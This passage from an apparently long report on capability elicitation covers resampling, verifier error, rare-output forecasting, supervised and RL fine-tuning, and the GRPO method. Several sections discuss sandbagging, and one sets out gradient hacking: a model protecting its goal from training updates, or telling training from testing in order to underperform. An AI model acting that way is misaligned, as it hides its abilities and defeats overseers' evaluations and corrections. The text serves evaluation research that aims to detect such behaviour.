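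McFadyen and colleagues also tested the model with and without feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points to the first-submission score with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A tester who gives this feedback acts as a perfect verifier. That is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked, but not for someone asking an open-ended expert question.

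Repeated attempts can't make up for a token budget that is too small for the task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it often ran out of tokens before it had written anything. When the researchers doubled the limit on two of the tasks, the agent passed 4 of 4 runs on them, up from 1 of 8. AISI found that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. A hundred attempts at one million tokens each would probably not have solved them.

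### Faulty verifiers

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to a problem are right, and that a verifier accepts all the right answers and also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 50 right ones and about 19 wrong ones. A randomly chosen accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 72\%.$$

This formula doesn't depend on N, so drawing more answers doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Accuracy after selection therefore never passes 72%, even though the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer rises from about 51% with ten answers to 99.9% with 100.

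Answers accepted by the same verifier are less likely to be right on harder problems. If 0.5% of the model's answers are right, an accepted answer is right about 20% of the time. If none are right, the verifier still has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 100 answers. A benchmark that used this verifier to score answers would then give the model a pass@100 of 87% on a problem it cannot solve.

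Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programming tests. They selected programs with the original HumanEval tests, then checked them with a much more thorough set. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the first set and fail the second. For some models, even unlimited sampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from the minority of problems with poor tests, so better tests would remove much of it.

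Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests, since someone might use it. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Problems that are still unsolved after many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a right one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

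A verifier that rejects some right answers does less damage, because the tester can draw more samples until it accepts one. More samples don't help if a test rejects every correct solution the model would write, like some that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Tests can also give different results on the same program, as they did for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Repeated attempts then give wrong programs more chances to pass by luck, although Brown and colleagues got similar results when they removed those problems.

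### Lucky guesses

A model can get a short-answer question right by guessing. Random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of hitting the right one at least once in ten tries. Coverage on a multiple-choice test therefore means very little, and McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Guessing also works on questions with numerical answers, but it takes more tries. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will include it about 63% of the time, and a model that can rule out some values will need fewer guesses for the same chance.

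Some very large gains from repeated sampling are hard to interpret. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, had at least one correct answer for 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues scored only the final answers, many of which are short, so some of the correct ones may be lucky guesses.

They did check for guessing in a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They read 105 of its solutions to grade-school problems that ended in the expected answer, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90%. On the five problems that the model solved in at most 10% of samples, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions. Three of the other four came from the problem with the wrong answer key. A tester can check for guessing in the same way by reading a sample of successes on the hardest questions, or can require a proof or a working program instead of a short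 answer.

### What zero successes prove

If a model's success rate on a task is $p$, it fails all of 300 independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p = 1\%$. A tester who sees all 300 attempts fail can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after $n$ attempts, all failures, is $3/n$.

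A success rate just under 1% would still produce nearly 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 300 attempts about 74% of the time, yet it would average ten successes in 10,000. The tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to one in 10,000.

Rare outputs matter when a model has many users. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When they took only the most likely reply, most of the models almost always refused. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, every model gave at least one harmful reply to many more of the requests.

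The limit of 1% applies to one task under one set-up. In the power electronics study, a long run of failures at the smaller token limit would have given no information about the success rate at the larger one. One attempt at each of 300 different tasks gives a weaker result, since it limits only the average success rate. The model could still solve nearly 1% of such tasks on every attempt.

Repeated attempts must be independent. If the temperature is close to zero, or the hosting service reuses stored replies, 300 attempts may produce only a few distinct replies. A model that deliberately fails will do so on every attempt, so repetition does not rule out sandbagging. If no attempt succeeds, RL fine-tuning may fail too, because it needs some successful attempts to reward.

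### Forecasting rare successes

Because 30,000 attempts per task are usually too expensive, researchers try to predict coverage at large $k$ from fewer samples. One method is to plot coverage against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and extend the line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show why the resulting predictions are often wrong. The method assumes that the estimates for different values of $k$ are independent, but they come from the same samples. The trend at small $k$ can also differ from the trend at large $k$. Some of the extended lines rose above 100% coverage.

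Their alternative is to estimate how success rates vary across the benchmark. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely, and then predict

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\, \beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\, \beta)},$$

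where $B$ is the beta function. The varied benchmark in the earlier table has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 9.5$. Kazdan and colleagues also spend most of the sampling budget on problems with the fewest successes so far, because the hard problems determine coverage at large $k$.

The forecasts were compared with results from 10,000 real samples per problem on mathematics, programming and harmful requests. The new method's forecasts were closer to these results than those of older methods across the models and datasets. But 10,000 samples were too few to check success rates below one in 10,000. A beta distribution also gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so predicted coverage always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, even if some problems are impossible for the model. If a model has never solved a problem, the forecast for that problem depends on the assumption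 that the problem resembles the others.

Another approach predicts how risky the most dangerous prompt in a large set will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability $p$ that each of several hundred prompts would produce a specific harmful output. They converted each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the small set, and they assume that real users will send prompts of the same kind.

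A tester with access to the weights can also make a rare output more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues used this technique, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, sampled replies from the adjusted model, and weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. A reply that the adjustment made a thousand times more likely counts as one thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

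The tests covered harmful replies, hallucination and flattery. The technique is harder to apply to skills, because the tester would need a version of the model that succeeds at the task more often but still writes solutions the original could plausibly produce.

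## I.i.d. fine-tuning: training on examples of the test task

In i.i.d. fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on solved examples of the task, then scores it on other questions from the same pool. Unlike prompting and sampling, this training changes the model's weights. "I.i.d." stands for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each training example and test question is a separate random draw from the same source.

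In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger gives the example of a set of multiple-choice questions about developing biological weapons. The tester divides the questions at random, fine-tunes the model on one part and tests it on the other. The score shows what the model can do after training on the task, but not whether it would help with a weapon without that training.

### The procedure

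A careful tester works in five steps:

1. Collect questions with good answers, and remove duplicates.
2. Divide them at random into a training part, a validation part and a test part.
3. Fine-tune several copies of the model on the training part with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the examples).
4. Score each copy on the validation part and keep the best.
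5. Run that copy once on the test part.

Choosing the settings on the test questions would inflate the score, just as it does when a tester chooses among prompts.

The model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are worked answers to the training questions. Training minimises the same kind of sum as for a soft prompt, but it adjusts the model's weights instead of a few added vectors. Each step makes the demonstrator's tokens a little more probable. Training does not use the model's own attempts. In RL, the data depend on what the model does, so Hubinger does not count RL as i.i.d. training.

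Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the weights and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ of size $d \times d$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times d$, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

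A random split makes a low score easier to interpret. If a tester trains on chemistry questions and tests on virology, a low score could mean that the model knows little virology, or that a habit such as refusing lowers its virology score and never came up in training. With a random split, such a habit should appear about as often in the training questions as in the test questions, so training can remove it. If the pool contains several versions of one question, a random split can leak answers from the training set to the test set, so the tester should keep all the versions in the same set.

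### Training on the test task

Fine-tuning also corrects for differences in how much training models have already had on a task, which a direct test cannot separate from differences in ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test when choosing training data. For instance, a developer might add question-and-answer data to pretraining or pick the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Neither practice requires the model to see the test questions, and the researchers consider both legitimate.

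Researchers evaluated 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam and GSM8K word problems. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

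To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of older models on the same task data. The copies gained an advantage much like that of the newer models. When they then trained both the originals and the copies further, the advantage disappeared.

Much of the newer models' gain on MMLU came from its question format, which lists the options and requires a letter as the answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to each answer's text, the newer models no longer did better. On the benchmarks ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage under this scoring but gained a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

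The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of worked solutions can teach a model both mathematics and the answer format. Equal scores after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the older models could learn the skill equally well, not that they already had it.

Fine-tuning also changed the scale at which capabilities seemed to emerge. Researchers call a capability emergent if small models score no better than chance and scores rise sharply beyond some scale. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at around $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A developer who watches small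 models for early signs of a dangerous skill might therefore see those signs sooner by fine-tuning the models first.

The training examples in these experiments had the same task as the test but came from a different distribution. MMLU's official training set is drawn from other multiple-choice benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes this set as focused on reading comprehension, whereas the test covers general knowledge.

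### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to many more benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training set. They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. If a benchmark had no validation set, they randomly set aside 20% of its training data for validation. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark, using low-rank fine-tuning for five epochs at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on the validation questions. They then tested the resulting 1,464 models without examples in the prompt.

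They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would rank the models in the same order, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For two rankings without ties, take every possible pair of models and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

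The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks would rank 24% of model pairs differently before fine-tuning and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions that had looked like an outlier, went from an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74.

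The benchmarks probably did not disagree mainly because models have different strengths, since equal training brought the rankings so close together. Zhang and colleagues found that a single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70%, and that this factor rose with pretraining compute. But the wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, makes agreement easier, because a large model will usually beat a tiny one on most tasks once both have been fine-tuned. Models of similar size might still differ in what they are good at.

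Nearly all the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, and only two required the model to generate an answer. The results may not carry over to agents or to much larger frontier models. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as over 20% of models failing to improve. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a tester looking for a dangerous capability can't leave out a task because the training failed.

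Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies do not easily allow fine-tuning of their models. For base models, there may be an indicator that doesn't require fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning any models, Zhang and colleagues ranked them by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, this ranking had an average rank correlation (tau) of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.51.

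### What a small fine-tune shows during pretraining

The developers of the base model 801-30B fine-tuned checkpoints to judge whether pretraining was still working. *No Second Run* describes how they gave each checkpoint a small round of supervised training, which they call tiny-SFT, on 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction following. This procedure is looser than i.i.d. fine-tuning because the data covered broad task types and were not a random split of the test benchmarks.

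Twice during pretraining, the model's average score without fine-tuning (its base score) levelled off while its score after tiny-SFT kept rising, so a developer who looked only at base scores might have stopped training too early. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score stayed near 61 while the score after tiny-SFT rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score stayed near 65 while the score after tiny-SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The two kinds of score come from different sets of benchmarks, so only their trends are comparable.

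The ranking of the checkpoints also changed after tiny-SFT. The developers compared the rankings before and after using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like tau, is 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.796 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for 10 later ones. Among the earlier checkpoints, the one ranked sixth before fine-tuning ranked first afterwards.

With only ten checkpoints, a correlation of 0.438 could be due to chance. The checkpoints' base scores also lay within 1.2 points of each other, so small errors could easily reorder them, and the developers did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds. The rising trend over many checkpoints is stronger evidence than any change in rank. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) likewise found that base models' scores on traditional benchmarks correlate only weakly with their performance after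 further training in a particular domain.

### Learning curves

A single score after fine-tuning depends on how much training the model received. The developers of 801-30B therefore also measured what they call learning aptitude, by testing a model at several points during fine-tuning and fitting

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $N_0$ is the amount at the first measurement. The intercept $b$ is the fitted score at that point, and the slope $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in training. Solving for the amount of training needed to reach a target score $s^*$ gives

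$$N^* = N_0 \cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}.$$

Suppose the target score is 60. A model with $b = 40$ and $k = 10$ needs $10^{20/10} = 100$ times $N_0$ training examples. A model with $b = 30$ and $k = 20$ needs only $10^{30/20} \approx 32$ times $N_0$, although it starts ten points lower. The two curves cross at $10N_0$, where both models score 50. A tester with fewer than $10N_0$ examples would therefore rank the models in the opposite order from a tester with more.

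Something similar happened on BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. At the first measurement, after 55 training steps, 801-30B scored 31.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But 801-30B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.3 for the Qwen model. From step 697 on, it led every time both models were measured at the same step, and it finished at 48.7, compared with 46.3 for Qwen.

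If both models had followed straight lines with those slopes from their first scores, 801-30B would not have caught up until around step 2,400. The first score can be far from the fitted line, so a tester should not extrapolate from one early measurement and an assumed slope.

On SWE-bench Pro, the test of software problems, 801-30B led from the start. It scored 27.0 after 30 steps, when the Qwen model scored zero, and 43.4 after 1,922 steps, when the Qwen model scored 8.8. Part of this lead may come from practice, because 801-30B's pretraining data included records of AI agents working on real software tasks, which is training on the test task on a very large scale. A logarithmic curve cannot describe the Qwen model's progress over its first three measurements, which were all zero. The curve must also flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100.

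The end of the curve is the most useful part for elicitation. If the score is still rising when the examples run out, the result is a loose lower bound on what the model can do. If the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in training, doubling the training would add about three points.

### When the demonstrations are weak or do not fit

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. To test bomb disposal or protein design, the tester would therefore need worked answers from experts, which are expensive. If the model is already better than the people who write the examples, training on their answers can make it worse.

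Adding RL may compensate for weak demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that combining supervised fine-tuning with RL reliably got good work from models that researchers had trained to underperform, even though the supervision came from a weaker source.

Correct answers can also be poor training material. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small base models on different solutions to the training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. People wrote one set of solutions. A stronger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote others, which the researchers sorted by whether the final answer was right. Gemma also paraphrased the human solutions without adding detail. The table gives the accuracy on 500 test problems.

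| Training solutions | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 30% |
| Human-written, then paraphrased by a model | 20% | 37% |
| Model-written, right final answer | 23% | 34% |
| Model-written, wrong final answer | 19% | 32% |

Without any training, Gemma-2-2B scored 12% with no examples in the prompt and 17% with four. Fine-tuning it on 7,500 correct human solutions did no better than the four-example prompt. The same was true of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 19% with either method. A tester who had fine-tuned the models only on human solutions could have concluded that training could not improve on prompting.

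Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the solutions resemble what the model being trained would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B predicted the human solutions less well, with a loss of 0.86 per token compared with 0.57 for the stronger model's correct solutions. Many solutions with wrong final answers still contained mostly sound steps, so the model could learn from them.

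Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be due to chance. All the figures are also somewhat too high, because the researchers reported the highest test accuracy each model reached during training. The seven-point gain from paraphrasing for Gemma-2-9B is harder to dismiss. But the researchers found that paraphrasing made the solutions only slightly more predictable, so another change in the text may have helped.

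The style of the training solutions did not make up for bad reasoning. After training on solutions that the stronger model had deliberately filled with errors, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell to 8%, below its score with no training. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of arithmetic operations, it reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

Model-written solutions can also be a poor match for the model being trained. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b lowered its model's score on a programming benchmark. The suspected cause is a conflict between the structure and level of detail of that reasoning and the model's own style. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that solutions outside a model's usual way of reasoning may lead to superficial imitation or memorisation.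 *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* notes that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores.

The problem is likely to be worse for reasoning models. If the demonstrations contain only final answers, training may teach the model to stop writing out its reasoning, as answer-only examples in a prompt can. Adding human-written reasoning to the demonstrations does not solve this if the model reasons differently. *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* points out that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, in which case people could not write demonstrations of that reasoning by hand.

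A tester can reduce these problems by paraphrasing expert answers, or by training on the model's own correct solutions. But a model that deliberately fails won't produce any correct solutions to train on, so the second method loses one of the main advantages of i.i.d. fine-tuning.

### Too few examples

Expert questions are often scarce, and a question used to train a model can't also be used to test it. Suppose a tester has 100 questions and reserves 20 for the test. If the model's true accuracy is 50%, the score will have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The tester can instead divide the questions into five groups and fine-tune five copies of the model, leaving out a different group each time. Each copy is tested on the group it was not trained on, so the score covers all 100 questions and its standard error falls to about 5 points.

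A low score may also mean that the model did not learn its training examples. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that models often get some of these examples wrong even after the training loss has levelled off. The causes vary and need different remedies. It is therefore worth testing the fine-tuned model on its training examples. If it fails many of them, the tester should fix the training before drawing any conclusion about the model. If it gets nearly all of them right but fails the new questions, it has probably memorised the answers without learning how to do the task.

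A random split makes the training and test parts alike on average, but a small training sample can easily miss a rare kind of question. If one kind makes up 1% of the pool, the probability that 50 training examples include none of it is $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$. With 300 examples, the probability falls to about 5%. If the pool has ten different tasks and the tester trains on five chosen at random, each task has an even chance of appearing only in the test.

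A missing 1% barely affects the average score, but it matters if that 1% contains the one skill the tester is worried about, or if a model sandbags only on the few questions with the most serious consequences. Training on the other questions might never change that behaviour. The tester should include several examples of any such skill in the training part and report the score on that skill separately.

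### Gradient hacking

I.i.d. fine-tuning is hard for a model to resist because the demonstrations already contain the right answers, and training makes those answers more probable even if the model would have chosen to write something else. According to Hubinger, the remaining assumption is that the model is not gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training updates so that they don't change it as intended.

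His example is a model that commits itself to failing badly at the training task if it notices that its goal has changed. Any update that altered the goal would then make the model's predictions worse. Since training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, it would tend to leave the goal unchanged. A model that protected its poor performance in a similar way could have a skill and still appear unable to learn it.

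Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult, because the model would have to predict how updates to its weights would affect its thinking, then change its thinking so that those updates had different effects. He expects i.i.d. fine-tuning to remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability, except with models that can record their commitments in a database or modify their own weights.

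Attempts to make models resistant to fine-tuning also suggest that gradient hacking is hard. Developers want such models so that people who download the weights cannot train away the safeguards. They can use the training algorithm to search for resistant weights, while a model would have to act through its own computations. Even so, further fine-tuning has undone this kind of protection. If people with full control of the training struggle to make a model resist fine-tuning, a current model is unlikely to manage it alone. This evidence covers only the methods people have tried and does not prove that no resistant weights exist. Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models to test more directly when fine-tuning is enough to recover a hidden skill.

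A model might also defeat the test without interfering with its training, if it can tell training and testing apart. On multiple-choice questions it has few clues, because a random split gives it the same kind of prompt in both cases and it has to supply only a letter. When the answer is long, the model predicts each token after the demonstrator's words during training, but after its own words during the test. A model that recognised its own writing could learn to imitate the demonstrator and still do badly when it wrote the whole answer itself.

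The success of weak supervision against sandbagging also relies on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment, according to MATS, a research mentoring programme that lists the study. A tester can make the two harder to distinguish by building training examples that switch between the model's own text and an expert's continuation at irregular points, so that the model can no longer tell from its own text that training is over.

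## RL fine-tuning: training on scored attempts

RL fine-tuning trains a model on its own scored attempts, so a tester who can tell whether an attempt succeeded doesn't need expert demonstrations. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger gives the example of testing whether a model can set up cloud computers and train other models on them. The tester can run this in a sandbox and check whether the new models work.

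Since the model isn't imitating anyone, a demonstrator's ability doesn't limit its score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which DeepSeek rewarded a base model only for reaching the right final answer and for keeping its reasoning inside the required tags. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, the competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. Its replies also grew much longer during training. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the token limit after 8,200 steps, so the earlier limit had been restricting the model's performance.

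### One round of GRPO

GRPO, the RL method in the earlier comparison with GEPA, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round has four steps:

1. Sample a group of $G$ attempts at the same question.
2. Score each attempt, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compute each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

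If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Written for whole attempts, the update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Making a good attempt more probable increases the sum only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. This limit keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much in a single update. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

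*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts. If only one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is $1/64 \approx 0.016$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{63}/64 \approx 0.124$. The success then has an advantage of $(1-0.016)/0.124 \approx 7.9$, and each failure has an advantage of $(0-0.016)/0.124 \approx -0.13$. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) notes that a lone success in a group of $G$ attempts has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$.

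| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7.94 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 32 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success is, the more strongly the update pushes the model towards it. But if all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that question.

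### When no attempt succeeds

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is very small. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.64% of groups of 64 contain a success, or about one group in 157. The other 156 groups cost just as much to sample and teach the model nothing.

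Whether RL can work with such a low success rate depends on the size of the run. DeepSeek trained its model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would have produced about 530 successes, even without improving. In a run of 100 steps, it would have produced about five. A tester who reports that RL failed to bring out a skill should therefore report how many attempts the model made.

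*What Broke & Why*, a practical account of RL training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. The fix was to start with an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually, and check before training that some groups of attempts contained both successes and failures. This check takes little compute because it needs only samples from the model before RL training.

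*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that the model's relative performance was worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (correlation −0.86). A weaker model fails more problems, so this doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance. Groups can also stop being useful because the model has improved. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of groups with identical rewards rose from about 40% to 69% during Qwen2.5-7B's training as its accuracy levelled off. A flat curve may therefore mean that the remaining questions are all too easy or too hard to learn from, and the model might still improve on questions in between.

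### Getting the first successes

One remedy is to begin with a little supervised fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each mathematics problem. They then picked ten problems that it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20 problems before running GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions complicate matters for a tester, because the model may have learned a new method from them.

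Easier tasks avoid that complication if the model can already do some of them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph search task that their base model never solved. They tried denser rewards, incentives for more varied attempts and better ways of assigning credit within an attempt, but the model didn't start learning until they added easier versions of the task. It eventually solved the hard version with no change to the RL algorithm. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) likewise trained on 1,000 tasks from existing software projects before 700 command-line tasks, because the base model did slightly better on the software project tasks.

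Starting the model partway through a hard task can also make the task easier. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the model receives the beginning of a reference solution and has to finish it. A controller adjusts how much of the solution the model sees to keep its success rate near a target, and in the final test the model sees none of it. But this method requires a written solution for each training problem, and testers often use RL because nobody can supply one.

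Partial credit lets the grader distinguish between failed attempts. A program that passes seven of ten tests can score 0.7 instead of zero, so a group with no full success may still contain useful differences in score. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used such rewards for 100 steps before switching to all-or-nothing scoring, and the model then improved faster and more steadily than with all-or-nothing scoring from the start. This doesn't contradict Prakash and Buvanesh, because partial credit helps only if some attempts earn more than others and the better ones lead towards a full solution.

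The gain from partial credit may also be only in speed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trained one copy of a model with partial credit and another without. The copy with partial credit improved faster early on, but by the end the two had the same result on 97% of the training tasks. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774, and they differed on only 97.

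Partial credit can reinforce wrong answers, because GRPO compares attempts only with others in their group. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.1, so the first attempt gets a positive advantage, and training makes that wrong answer more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this is common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail. In *AdaC-GRPO*, which trained models on Sudoku puzzles presented as images, partial credit reinforced attempts that satisfied some rules locally but broke the puzzle as a whole. To avoid a similar problem, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* gives a program credit for each new requirement it meets, but scores it zero if it breaks anything that worked before.

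Scoring the individual steps of a solution can also take a lot of compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) judged each step by having the model continue from it several times and seeing how often it reached the right answer. These continuations used 91% of all the tokens the model generated. On a small Qwen model, the method beat ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but ended 14.3 percentage points behind when both used the same number of tokens. A tester with a fixed number of tokens would therefore have done better with the simpler reward.

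### Training without an answer key

RL usually needs a grader that has the right answer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) presents a method that nearly removes this requirement. Like the earlier work that trains every model before testing it, the method aims to keep differences in practice from looking like differences in ability, but it needs no training set. It uses GRPO in two stages. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn what form of answer the task requires. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. The model writes 32 replies to each question, and those that agree with the most common answer earn the reward.

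Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those groups had published scores that averaged 27.07 points higher than the base model's. After every model went through the two stages, this gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task, while learning from a strong teacher can bring lasting gains.

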